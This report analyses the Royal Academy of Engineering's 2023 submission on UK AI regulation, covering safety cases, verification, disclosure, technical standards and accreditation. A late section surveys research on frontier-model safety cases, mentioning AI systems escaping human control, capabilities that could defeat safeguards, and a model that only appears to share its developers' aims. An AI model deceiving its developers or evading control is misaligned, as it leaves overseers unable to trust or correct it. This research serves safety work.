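# The Royal Academy of Engineering's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

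## The white paper, the consultation and the Academy's submission

In June 2023 the Royal Academy of Engineering, the UK's national academy for engineers, answered a government consultation on how the country should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). It wrote on behalf of the National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC), an Academy-led partnership of 43 professional engineering organisations representing 450,000 engineers. The Academy broadly supported the government's plan and asked for evidence that AI systems are safe in use, technical standards that developers and regulators can apply in practice, and regulators with more expertise and closer links to one another. The government's response to the consultation, published in February 2024, did not name the Academy or the NEPC.

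### What the government proposed

The plan appeared on 29 March 2023 in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, which is a formal statement of intended policy. An earlier policy paper, from July 2022, had drawn comments from more than 130 people and organisations. At the centre of the revised plan were five principles for every sector of the economy:

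- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their lives, with continual assessment and management of the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** The relevant people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses an AI system and, to a degree that depends on the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness.** AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
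- **Accountability and governance.** Organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

Ministers did not want a new law at first, arguing that legislating too early would burden businesses and make it harder to respond to changes in the technology. Existing regulators were to apply the principles in their own fields, using the powers they already had, and to issue guidance on how to comply. The department also chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A customer-service chatbot for an online clothes shop, for example, would not be treated the same way as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. The department described AI by two traits rather than giving it a fixed legal definition.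 The first, adaptivity, means that a system infers patterns from data and may do things its programmers did not foresee. The second, autonomy, which the Academy's engineers knew better, means that a system can make decisions without a human's ongoing control.

Some businesses and regulators doubted that voluntary principles would work, and some regulators worried that they had no statutory basis for applying them. The department therefore said it expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the five principles when parliamentary time allowed. The duty would have been fairly light, since a regulator that showed it had taken account of the principles could still have decided that its sector needed no action. The department also said it would drop the duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without one.

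Other work made sense only across the whole economy. The department proposed to do this inside government, without creating a new AI regulator. These central functions included a register of AI risks, horizon scanning, evaluation of the framework, guidance for regulators and the public, and checks on how well UK rules fitted with those of other countries. They also included support for a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that helps firms try out new products with regulators involved.

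The Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed these plans in a statement from Nick Jennings, who chaired its Engineering Policy Centre Committee. Jennings said that the five principles covered the core requirements of well-governed AI and were consistent with the NEPC's own work. He added that AI contributed a reported £3.7 billion to the UK economy, and that investment in regulating it, including a sandbox, should be in proportion to that potential value.

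The demand is reasonable, but the £3.7 billion figure is weak support for it. The white paper gives that figure as an estimate of the AI sector's gross value added (roughly, the value of what AI companies produce minus what they buy in), so it leaves out most of what AI might do for a hospital or a power grid. Jennings mentioned healthcare and decarbonisation as further reasons to invest, but named no sum. Economic value is also an imperfect guide to what regulation should cost, because a small application in a nuclear plant may need far more scrutiny than a large one in advertising.

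### How the engineers prepared their answer

The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) based its submission, *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, largely on a project it had begun in 2019, before the white paper, on the safety and ethics of autonomous systems. These are machines or software that decide or act without a human operator, such as self-driving vehicles. An expert working group steered the project, which included detailed studies of transport and healthcare. The NEPC acknowledged that autonomous systems were not quite the subject of the consultation, but argued that the work was relevant because most of these systems rely on AI to some extent.

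The Academy's workshop on technical standards on 28 April 2022 shaped the submission more than any other event in that project. It brought together standards bodies, companies, academics and regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The National Engineering Policy Centre published an account of the workshop, *Autonomous systems* (2023), in the same month as the white paper. The participants concentrated on transparency, failsafe design and verification (checking that a whole system meets its design specification). Only transparency appears by name among the government's five principles, so Jennings was only partly right that the two sets of ideas chimed. In its submission, the Academy asked for failsafe design and verifiability to sit beneath the principles as well.

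The workshop ended with four calls to action, on cooperation between regulators, training for regulators, new standards and the use of standards by industry. All four reappear in the submission almost word for word, with small additions such as a role for the AI Standards Hub, a UK body that promotes standards for AI. Much of the advice the government received in June 2023 was therefore more than a year old, from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Whether its age is a weakness depends on the subject. Regulators were still short of skills, but public debate about AI had moved towards large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

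More recent material came from two roundtables that BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, organised for the Office for AI, the unit within the department that handled the consultation. BCS (2023) described the roundtable on managing risk and safety in engineering as a joint event with the NEPC, and the submission dates it to 5 June 2023. According to BCS's *AI Regulation*, the 17 people present included two officials from the Office for AI and Natasha McCarthy, who ran the NEPC's policy work at the Academy as an associate director. Four others, Chris Elliott, Gordon Meadow, Robert Merrall and Andrew Chadwick, belonged to the NEPC's working group on autonomous systems. Outside participants included computer scientists from Edinburgh, York and Leeds, but where the roundtable agrees with the NEPC's earlier reports, the agreement comes partly from the same people.

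The other roundtable dealt with AI and marginalised communities. BCS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) regulation* (2023) lists Brittany Hsieh, a senior policy adviser at the Academy, among the participants, and an Office for AI official as an observer. Much of the submission's material on fairness comes from this discussion, in slightly different wording. Marc Goblot, who campaigns for better technology for disabled people, had said that disabled people should help to shape the technology meant to make their lives easier. The submission made this point about disadvantaged individuals in general.

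A technical claim from the roundtable also became stronger in the submission. Adam Leon Smith of BCS had told the roundtable that making a model work well across many different groups would reduce its accuracy for the so-called average person, and that there might eventually be a technical remedy, though not within five years or so. The submission's broader version is that scaling up a single model will "inevitably reduce its effectiveness for individuals". Smith's trade-off is a real problem in machine learning, but the broader claim does not follow from it, since a model that has learned from more kinds of people may well serve some people better.

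The submission is undated. It cites the roundtable of 5 June, and the consultation closed on 21 June 2023, so the Academy must have sent it between those dates if it met the deadline. The text describes an international standard on AI management systems as due in late 2023, which is consistent with that timing. *Engineering Responsible AI*, the index of AI work on the Academy's website, gives a publication date of February 2024, but that is when the document went online. The same entry also lists input from Academy Fellows and earlier consultation responses among the submission's sources.

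### Which questions the engineers answered

The department asked 33 questions, and the NEPC answered 15 of them.

| Subject of the questions | Answered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| The five principles, transparency and redress | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4 |
| A statutory duty on regulators | 7, 8 | none |
| Central functions | 9 to 13 | 14 |
| Monitoring and evaluation | none | 15 to 18 |
| Regulators' capabilities | 20 | 19 |
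| Tools for trustworthy AI | 21 | none |
| Overall approach | 22 | none |
| Legal responsibility | L1 | L2 (two parts), L3 |
| Foundation models | none | F1 to F3 |
| Sandboxes and testbeds | none | S1 to S4 |

Some of these gaps mean little. Question 19 was for regulators and L3 was for businesses. Question 14, on how to avoid contradictory guidance from different regulators, overlaps with what the Academy wrote elsewhere about consistent language across sectors. Other gaps are harder to explain. Questions 3 and 4 asked whether people harmed by AI could get redress, which is one of the five principles, but the submission has almost nothing on it beyond a remark that disclosure matters most where someone could challenge a decision. On liability, the Academy noted how hard it is to assign moral responsibility when humans and machines share a task and pointed to a research project on the problem,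 but took no position on who should be legally liable. The omission of sandboxes is also odd, since Jennings had singled out a sandbox for investment in March.

The most consequential omission concerns foundation models, AI models that are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. The department had asked whether foundation models would make it difficult to determine legal responsibility, and whether measuring the computing power behind them could help to govern them. The NEPC had spent four years working on machines with a defined job in a defined setting, such as vehicles and hospital devices, and probably had little ready to offer. The Academy sent evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on large language models in September 2023, more than two months after the consultation closed.

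### How far the submission can be traced

In the white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had promised a reply within six months, but it took more than ten. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) came out on 6 February, and the figures in its annex on method show how small a part any one submission played. Officials received 409 written responses, 232 through an online survey and 177 by email. They discarded 50 as duplicates, blanks or spam, leaving 359. They also spoke to 364 people directly, 278 of them at 19 roundtables.

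The department named only respondents who had used the online survey and consented to its privacy terms. Its list has 207 names, and neither the Academy nor the NEPC is among them. The Academy probably sent its response by email, but this is an inference, since two survey responses carried no name and the department also accepted responses by post. Organisations missing from the list may still have responded. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) dates the comments in its *AI regulation* (2023) to 20 June 2023, and the Academy of Medical Sciences (2023) published a response dated June 2023, but neither organisation is on the list.

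If the submission did arrive by email, it was probably one of the 66 emailed responses in the final analysis that followed the order of the questions. Officials read these individually and, for questions with fixed options, converted each written answer into a point on a scale of agreement. For the first question, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had published two wordings. The main text of the white paper asked whether requiring organisations to disclose their use of AI would "improve" transparency, while an annex asked whether it would "adequately ensure" transparency. The NEPC's answer would have been hard to convert because it considered disclosure desirable but far from sufficient, which meant agreeing with the first wording and disagreeing with the second. The department settled on "improve" in a correction slip on 4 July 2023, after the consultation had closed,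 but still reported that a majority agreed disclosure would "adequately ensure" transparency.

The written summaries are also hard to trace to particular respondents, because officials named no one. They used "some" when between a tenth and a fifth of respondents shared a view, and "a few" when fewer did.

The roundtables can be traced more clearly in the annex, where the department thanks BCS, among other partners, for helping to organise them and summarises three events on AI safety, legal responsibility and a government research programme. Several points in that summary are close to the BCS account of the engineering roundtable. Officials noted that safety measures would have to cover both immediate and long-term risks; Ibrahim Habli of the University of York had said nearly the same thing. They also noted that the technical obscurity of AI makes it hard to determine the cause of a harm;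 Elliott had complained of black boxes that do not reveal how a risk came about. They recorded a call to certify AI engineers and developers to raise public confidence, which Carolyn Ten Holter of the University of Oxford had made in the closing discussion. The government's summary does not include Habli's warning at the same roundtable that a certificate does not always mean competence.

The BCS account and the government's annex also describe the roundtable on marginalised communities in similar terms, and both use the phrase "co-creation and collaboration with marginalised communities".

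These matches are good evidence that what people said at the roundtables reached the officials who wrote the government response, as expected given that BCS had convened the events for the Office for AI, whose staff attended. They are much weaker evidence about the submission, because the officials could have written the same paragraphs without reading it. They also do not prove that a given remark came from the engineers, because the department merged three events into one summary and calls for certification were common in 2023. Finally, they show only what officials wrote down, and recording a view in an annex does not mean that policy changed.

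The NEPC's ideas could also reach government through other respondents. The submission recommends guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York on safety cases, which are written demonstrations that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. It also suggests a health-sector advice service run by several regulators as a model for the central functions. Both the York programme and the advice service answered the online survey and are named on the published list.

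## Showing that an AI system is safe

Much of the submission depends on distinctions between terms that people often use interchangeably. The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) uses "AI" for the broad set of technologies that to some degree mimic human intelligence or decision-making, and "machine learning" for models and systems that learn from data and change how they operate as a result. Autonomy is a separate property, and people in transport mostly use the word for vehicles that navigate themselves. The NEPC gives no firm definition of automation, but gives the example of a system that advises a human expert.

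The categories only partly overlap. Software that flags suspicious X-rays for a radiologist may use machine learning without being autonomous. The NEPC wanted regulators to distinguish between the terms because the risks differ. A radiologist can catch the X-ray software's error before it harms a patient, whereas a driverless car's error can cause harm before anyone has a chance to catch it.

### Models and systems

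The submission distinguishes between an AI model and an AI-enabled system. The model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. The system consists of the model, its deployment settings, its interface and often a human decision maker. The NEPC cited a Microsoft Research blog post for this definition. It argued that regulators would need the distinction to apply the government's principles, especially those on safety, fairness and accountability.

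Developers usually judge a model by comparing its outputs with known right answers. Accuracy is the share that it gets right. For numerical predictions they often use mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here n is the number of predictions, yᵢ is a true value and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction of it. Squaring the errors stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out and gives large ones more weight. A model that misjudges three distances by 1, 1 and 4 metres has a mean squared error of 6. That figure doesn't measure the consequences of the errors. A 4-metre error may not matter on an empty road but may kill someone at a junction. For self-driving cars and autonomous trains, the NEPC therefore wanted to count accidents, deaths and serious injuries, and to analyse how far the AI had caused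 them.

The two kinds of measure can give very different results. Suppose, to take an example that is not in the submission, that a car's detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of camera frames. The camera takes ten frames a second and the car is travelling at 30 miles per hour, so it covers about 13 metres during ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent of one another, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01 to the power of ten, or 10⁻²⁰, which is low enough to ignore. But if a single cause such as darkness produces them all, a detector that misses the first frame will probably miss the next nine as well, and the probability can approach 1%. The detector's miss rate is 1% in both cases, so to tell them apart an engineer has to look at the whole system, including where and when the car drives, whether it has radar as well as a camera, and how it reacts when the detector's confidence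 is low.

The NEPC also pointed out that a strong model does little good if the interface confuses the user. Its other example, a system whose training data leaves some people out, fits the distinction less well, because training data shapes the model itself. A developer could find that fault early by measuring accuracy separately for each group.

In its response of February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted the substance of this argument but did not adopt its vocabulary. It repeated that the level of risk depends on where and how people use AI, which is a system-level view. But it defined two of the three types in a box on types of AI system as foundation models.

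The department had a good reason to look at models directly, because one flaw in a general-purpose model can cause harm in several sectors at once, and the organisations that deploy the model may be unable to find or fix it. A hospital and a recruitment firm could each assess its own system carefully and both miss the same bias. Accident statistics could reveal such a flaw only after people had been harmed.

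### Why testing is not enough

The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) warned that AI is hard to verify because it can be non-deterministic, meaning that the same input may not always produce the same output. Andrew White of the Office for Nuclear Regulation discussed this problem at the Academy's 2022 workshop. According to the NEPC's report of the event, the nuclear regulator does not tell operators which standards to follow, but it requires explicit evidence that a system is safe. For conventional software, an operator must submit a safety case showing that it has reduced the risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the regulator expects the software to be mainly deterministic.

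AI makes that expectation hard to meet, because an operator cannot supply evidence for every possible outcome. The regulator accepts that AI systems will fail, but how they will fail is largely unknown. White's organisation still considered the technology worthwhile for its potential benefits, and saw its job as defining the acceptable level of risk.

A deterministic program that passes a test once will pass it every time, but a non-deterministic program may fail on the next run, so the tester has to repeat the test and estimate the probability of failure. If the program passes 300 times without failing, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a program that failed 1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without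 a death to show that its rate was below one death per 100 million miles.

The NEPC's submission conflated non-determinism with another difficulty, which is that a system may fail on inputs nobody has tested. It contrasted deterministic systems with those that "may behave in unexpected ways", and linked the difference to whether a system keeps learning or is locked. But a locked image classifier, which will normally give the same answer to the same photograph, can still be badly wrong about a new one. A locked language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. For a self-driving car, the variety of the world outside is probably a bigger problem than non-determinism. Participants in the 2022 workshop noted that many regulators still relied on methods that assume predictable hazards, which for any non-trivial autonomous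 system were likely to be "unpredictably wrong".

The NEPC proposed combining several kinds of evidence, as recommended in a guide that the IEEE, an international engineering body, was then developing. Mathematical proof can establish some properties of a design with certainty. Simulation shows how the system behaves in chosen scenarios, and statistical methods estimate how often it will fail. Developers can also test the riskier scenarios in the real world, and a monitor can check during use that the system stays within predicted limits. All this evidence concerns whether the system meets its specification, so it helps much less if the specification is wrong, for example because its writers did not consider pedestrians in dark clothing.

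### Labels, watermarks and public records

Disclosure, the subject of the first consultation question, is a much lighter measure, and the NEPC thought it "far from sufficient", especially where lives are at stake. With a reliable watermark on the output of a large language model (a signal marking it as AI-generated), a clinician or regulator would know to be careful. The NEPC saw little value in a similar label on a self-driving car's perception system, since the regulator would already have assessed the vehicle and the label would make no obvious difference to the user. A label also would not show how the AI might fail. People often care that a computer made a decision, whether or not it used AI, so a rule limited to AI would miss some of these cases.

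Government practice was already closer to the engineers' view than the consultation question suggested. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a set format for public bodies to explain how and why they use algorithmic tools, including those without AI, in their decisions. In February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that it was making the standard compulsory for all government departments, in stages over the year, and planned to extend it across the public sector. These records give people more information than a label does, but they don't prove that a tool is safe. The new requirement also did not apply to private companies.

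The NEPC had asked for reliable watermarks, and the department wanted to be sure that any such measure was robust and hard to override. Watermarks and public records don't help much when someone on the phone to a machine wants to know what it is. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute, the government's research body on advanced AI, introduced RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose their identity when a user asks. It covers five languages, in text and speech.

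Disclosure also has to suit its audience. The NEPC distinguished experts, such as accident investigators and lawyers, from users and the wider public, and recommended the standard IEEE 7001 because it covers both groups. It had found that in healthcare, clinicians want enough explanation to accept some moral responsibility for a decision, while the public tends to want something more like a large clinical trial. The NEPC also suggested that verifying a whole system makes the basis for its actions discoverable. This is less convincing, because a neural network can pass every test in its specification while its developers remain unable to explain a particular decision.

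### Safety cases

The NEPC wanted evidence as well as disclosure. Engineers in safety-critical industries have for decades set out such evidence in safety cases. As the NEPC described it, a safety case covers the hazards of using AI in a specific context, the level of risk they pose, and what the developer is doing to reduce it. For the imaginary car above, one hazard would be hitting a pedestrian the camera missed in the dark. The developer would estimate how often this is likely to happen on the roads where the car will drive, explain what lowers the risk (perhaps radar and a lower speed at night), and support each claim with test results. The case would hold only for those roads, since tests on well-lit city streets provide little evidence of how safe the car would be on country lanes.

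The NEPC also wanted developers to publish their safety cases. It credited the idea to contributors at the June 2023 roundtable, who thought publication would benefit the public, developers and users. The NEPC added that published cases could serve as examples to follow and increase public trust. BCS did not mention safety cases in its own summary of the roundtable, so it is unclear how much support the proposal had among participants.

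The main objection, which the NEPC raised itself, is that AI companies may be unwilling to put much detail into a public document because they compete hard and want to protect their intellectual property. One contributor to the roundtable replied that public bodies should take the lead. That would help, but public bodies often buy their AI from the same companies, so they would face the same conflict when negotiating contracts. Those that are large customers can, however, make publication a condition of the sale.

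The objection also matters less because a safety case can serve most of its purpose without being published. A nuclear operator writes one to satisfy its regulator, who can read confidential material. An AI company could likewise give the full case to a regulator and publish a summary without the trade secrets. Many respondents to the consultation told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that complex technical information should go to regulators and independent verifiers rather than to the public.

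Safety cases nevertheless appear nowhere in the government response or its annexes. The department came closest when it said that developers of powerful and potentially dangerous systems should assess the risks thoroughly before release. It also said that the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, would not designate any system as "safe", because it was not clear that the available techniques could justify doing so. A safety case only has to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use, so this caution, though sensible, is not a reason to reject safety cases. They also leave the burden of proof with the developer instead of a government laboratory.

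### What counts as safe

Whether an AI system is safe enough depends on what safety includes. The NEPC objected to using the term "AI safety" only for online harms, and asked that it also cover physical injury and death. Contributors to the roundtable wanted the government to define safety more clearly. They thought a good definition could set out for regulators which hazards cut across sectors and how far to reduce certain risks. It would also have to specify whether it applied to AI technologies or to AI-enabled systems.

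In the BCS account of the discussion, Ibrahim Habli reminded the others that safety is not absolute. Adam Leon Smith came closest to offering a test, saying that nobody should rely on AI in a safety-critical setting unless it makes the overall system safer. This standard is demanding because it requires measuring how safe the system was before the AI was introduced. Robert Merrall used farming to show what happens without an agreed measure. A labour shortage there had led to calls for rapid automation, and the safety of robots that work alongside people seemed to depend on what insurers would accept.

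The glossary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's response defined safety and security together as "the protection, wellbeing, and autonomy of civil society and the population", and added that the department often used "safety" to mean preventing AI-related harms. This definition is broad enough to include a death on the road, but it does not mention physical harm or help a regulator decide whether to let the imaginary car drive at night. The department's approach left such decisions to the regulators of each sector, and the NEPC itself expected them to write their own guidance on acceptable risk. A single threshold for every use of AI would have been a mistake, but the department could easily have named death and injury in its definition.

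By then, "AI safety" had come to mean the safety of the most advanced models. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech on the subject on 26 October 2023, a week before an international summit, and the Royal Academy of Engineering responded with a statement from Natasha McCarthy. She welcomed the summit and the new safety institute, and asked for engineers to have a voice in a planned Global Expert Panel. She called for action on the short-term risks that AI already posed as well as on longer-term risks and misuse. She also urged the field to learn from past accidents, particularly in safety-critical systems. Chris Elliott had made a similar argument at the June roundtable, crediting the safety of flying to thorough investigations that look for causes rather than someone to blame. But McCarthy did not repeat the requests for safety cases or for a definition of safety that includes deaths,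 although the government had not yet answered either.

### Human control

The NEPC saw a strong argument for meaningful human control over AI, a need that had come up in its work on healthcare. For example, a professional might be able to refuse to use an AI-based decision aid in a particular case, or to get an explanation before acting on its recommendation.

The NEPC wrote that the roundtable had not addressed human control, but the first key point in the BCS summary is concern about deploying AI too early and without human oversight. Austin Tate of the University of Edinburgh had wanted policymakers to put humans in command of AI decision-making, and Smith had worried whether there would be enough oversight to prevent harm. The NEPC may have meant only that nobody had discussed the specific powers it went on to propose, but it still understated the support for its own position.

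The proposal suits decision aids much better than autonomous systems, which were the NEPC's main subject. A doctor has time to question a recommendation, but a passenger cannot review a car's decision to brake. Elsewhere in the submission, the NEPC acknowledged that there is often no human on hand to intervene when an autonomous system fails, and it wanted failsafe mechanisms for that reason. Even a doctor who is entitled to refuse the software's recommendations may stop doing so after it has been right a few hundred times.

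On human control, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology pointed to a data protection bill then before Parliament, which would let people contest a significant decision made entirely by computer or ask for a human to intervene. This would give the person affected some control after the decision, whereas the NEPC's approach would give control to the professional using the system before the decision. The bill would also have allowed organisations to make such decisions on more legal grounds. For more advanced systems, the department only raised questions, including how AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) would ask for approval before acting and how people could interrupt them.

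### Safety cases for the most advanced models

According to the NEPC, the York guidance on safety cases was already influencing standards and regulation in 2023. The guidance covered machine learning, the form of AI typically used in critical applications. Researchers have since tried to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

An early survey, *Safety Cases* (2024), listed sixteen arguments that a developer might use and rated each on whether it was practical, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. Among the highest-rated were monitoring, testbeds and "externalized reasoning", which relies on a model working through problems in a form that people can read. The ratings describe methods as they stood in March 2024.

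British government researchers have since taken up the idea that the government response left out. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes how its staff study the risk that AI systems escape human control. They borrow methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, in which an engineer starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then write "safety case sketches" to find gaps in existing safeguards, and design tests for the capabilities that could defeat those safeguards. The sketches are research tools that show what evidence is missing, and nobody uses them to approve products. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is one such sketch, built around a technique in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors.

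It is disputed whether this work keeps enough of the engineering tradition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines what it calls "alignment safety cases", the approach that frontier developers have adopted, and concludes that they depart from many basic methods of safety-critical engineering and are less effective as a result. As an alternative, it considers how a safety case and a risk assessment might address two hazardous events: a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. This is close to what the NEPC described in 2023.

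The harder problem is that the NEPC's kind of safety case depends on a specific use, and a general-purpose model has thousands. The developer could try to write one case for all of them, but it would have little idea where the model will be used. Or each hospital and business could write its own, but as the department had warned, they may be unable to assess the model inside their systems.

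## Technical standards and professional accreditation

Regulators need an agreed way to judge the evidence in a safety case, whoever writes it. The government's five principles are too general for this. For example, "appropriate transparency" does not specify how much a carmaker's vehicle should record, or for whom. The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) therefore wanted to supplement the principles with technical standards, which are published specifications or guides, agreed by a standards body, for assessing products or processes. Participants in the 2022 workshop had agreed that standards offer a practical and consistent way to assess a system, while leaving room to discuss what is safe enough in a particular setting. They also thought that each sector would need some standards of its own.

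### Five standards

IEEE 7001 is the easiest of the NEPC's examples to connect with a principle. It defines levels of transparency that IEEE (2022) describes as measurable and testable. According to the NEPC's report of the workshop, a buyer can specify a level before anyone builds the system, and an assessor can check whether the finished system meets it. A hospital ordering a delivery robot could set one level for patients who meet it in the corridor and another for whoever investigates a collision.

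IEEE 7009 offers methods for designing failsafe mechanisms and for measuring and certifying how safely a system fails. The NEPC expected each sector to adapt the standard. It contrasted a self-driving car, which may be safest if it pulls over and stops, with a robot in a nuclear facility, which may create a new hazard if it stops halfway through moving radioactive material.

The NEPC took its advice to combine several kinds of evidence from IEEE P2817, a guide to verification. The guide helps developers put together a process that suits their needs and resources. It offers options and sets no requirements, so a regulator could not fail a company for departing from it.

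ISO/IEC 42001, a joint standard from two international standards bodies, applies to organisations. According to UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, the standard covers areas including leadership, risk management and operational controls. The NEPC expected it to bring a "step-change" in how organisations approach AI and what they ask of their suppliers. ISO/IEC 23894, from the same bodies, gives guidance on managing the risks of developing, selling or using AI.

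ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI but sets no performance requirements for its products, so a company can meet the whole standard and still sell a car whose camera misses pedestrians at night. In its discussion of ethics, the NEPC wrote that society either sets expectations for products or requires companies to build an ethical approach into their structure. It did not say which it preferred, although its demand for evidence about whole systems suggests that it favoured expectations for products.

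| Standard | Subject | How the NEPC described it in June 2023 | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency | Existing | March 2022 |
| IEEE 7009 | Failsafe design | Existing | July 2024 |
| IEEE P2817 | Verification | In development | Still a draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems | Due in late 2023 | December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | Due shortly | February 2023 |

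The NEPC misstated the status of two of the five standards. It called ISO/IEC 23894 forthcoming about four months after publication. It also wrote that the failsafe standard "establishes" a baseline, although its own workshop report had correctly described the standard as still in development. IEEE (2024) published the final version more than a year after the consultation closed. These small errors support the NEPC's complaint that regulators and developers often do not know which standards exist.

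Standards also appear slowly. IEEE 7001 took more than five years from project approval to publication, and IEEE 7009 took seven. Signe Redfield, who had presented IEEE's *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems* at the 2022 workshop, was still working on it four years later. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) reported in June that the guide was "approaching completion" after six years. IEEE still listed it as an active project in August.

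### Who sets the bar

The NEPC wrote that established companies tend to set standards, because the committees fill up with people who can afford to attend. It added that some companies will try to manipulate any standard to their advantage. For example, a carmaker that knows which night-time scenes a test will use can tune its camera to those scenes. The NEPC also warned that relying too much on codes and standards written by industry could put users at risk. It still saw a use for voluntary codes, such as those for trials of autonomous ships and vehicles, which guide developers while the law is being updated.

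The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) proposed that standards bodies cooperate on global standards, with the UK playing an active part. This would do little to help small companies and charities take part, since international committees are no cheaper to attend than national ones. Funding their places would help more, but the NEPC did not ask for that.

At the June 2023 roundtable, according to BCS, Ibrahim Habli said that AI needed no more principles and that professional bodies should provide practical guidance instead. The NEPC did not report this view, and it suggested design practice, operational context and human interaction as further principles. But it also thought that a duty based on principles would be hard to carry out without guidance for each field. Habli was right to put guidance first, because a developer who already accepts that AI should be safe will probably learn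 more from practical advice, such as how to test a camera in the dark, than from a sixth principle.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology made a more concrete proposal. It wanted the government to fund safety guidance from a trusted institution, either as standards from BSI, the UK's national standards body, or as Approved Codes of Practice from the Health and Safety Executive. It described both as robust benchmarks without legal force. The codes have more legal weight than this suggests, because a company that is prosecuted and has not followed one must show that it complied with the law in some other way.

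### International standards, British application

The NEPC thought that AI development was too fast and too international for the UK to write its own standards. It warned that trying to do so would isolate the country and delay the arrival of the newest systems. The UK could still decide how to apply international standards to suit its people, institutions and economy.

The levels in IEEE 7001 show how this could work. A British regulator could require a higher level of transparency for a hospital robot than for a warehouse robot, while the manufacturer ran the same tests for every country. This would fail if the regulator added so many conditions that it effectively created a British standard. The NEPC did not say how much tailoring would be too much. It also welcomed BSI's work on standards for AI in healthcare and self-driving vehicles as a chance for the UK to lead. That position fits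 the rest of its argument better if other countries adopt the resulting standards than if only the UK uses them.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) largely agreed in its February 2024 response. It restated the white paper's layered approach, in which regulators build on standards that suit any sector and use more specific ones where the context requires them. It welcomed respondents' praise for the AI Standards Hub, through which the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory had offered training and information since October 2022. DSIT also backed global standards and said it supported British participants in the bodies that write them. It named ISO 42001 as an example of a standard on AI risk, although ISO/IEC 23894 deals with risk more directly and was already a year old.

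DSIT did not address the concern about incumbents in its discussion of standards. It said it wanted an inclusive process with many kinds of stakeholder, but did not say who would pay for those who cannot afford to attend. It offered more on getting standards adopted. The NEPC had asked public procurement bodies to promote standards for safe and ethical development, and DSIT announced AI Management Essentials, a scheme that would set a minimum standard of good practice for companies selling AI. It planned to consult on making the scheme compulsory for suppliers to the public sector.

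### Accrediting developers and users

When the department asked what was missing from the central functions, the NEPC suggested that the government work with universities, accrediting institutions and companies on accreditations for both developing and using AI. The NEPC was concerned that quality might suffer as better tools made it easier for newcomers to build AI systems.

In the UK's quality system, accreditation is a check on the bodies that certify people, products or processes. The NEPC seems to have meant certification, but it did not specify what would be certified. It wanted the scheme to ensure competency, which suggests certifying people, but also to reflect the life cycle of models and systems, which suggests certifying products. These need different rules, because an engineer's qualification can remain useful for years, while a certificate for a model may be out of date as soon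 as the developer retrains it.

The NEPC left out some ideas in the BCS account of the roundtable that would have made the proposal more specific. Gordon Meadow suggested a standard set of use cases, each stating the competencies required and who is accountable. Adam Leon Smith thought sandboxes could help assess the skills people need to use AI systems. The NEPC also left out Habli's warning that a certificate does not always mean competence.

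Habli's point is a good argument against weak certificates. An exam shows what someone knew on the day, which may not mean much two years later in a field that moves this fast. But a hospital hiring a developer usually can't test the candidate's skills itself, so a certificate based on observed work, with an expiry date, would be useful. In July 2023, three weeks after the consultation closed, the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, then called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, published *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains*, which looked at how certification had worked in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. The unit concluded that effective schemes are adaptable and transparent, and draw on a broad range of views.

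In February 2024, DSIT reported that respondents wanted external certification against technical standards, but proposed no certification scheme. It promised an introductory guide to AI assurance, the practice of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy.

### From accreditation to assurance

In September 2025, DSIT published a plan for the companies that check other organisations' AI, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). DSIT counted 524 companies in the wider assurance market, with a gross value added of £1.01 billion in 2024, but found that the quality of what they sold was unclear. Certificates in AI assurance already existed, but no UKAS-accredited body issued them. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

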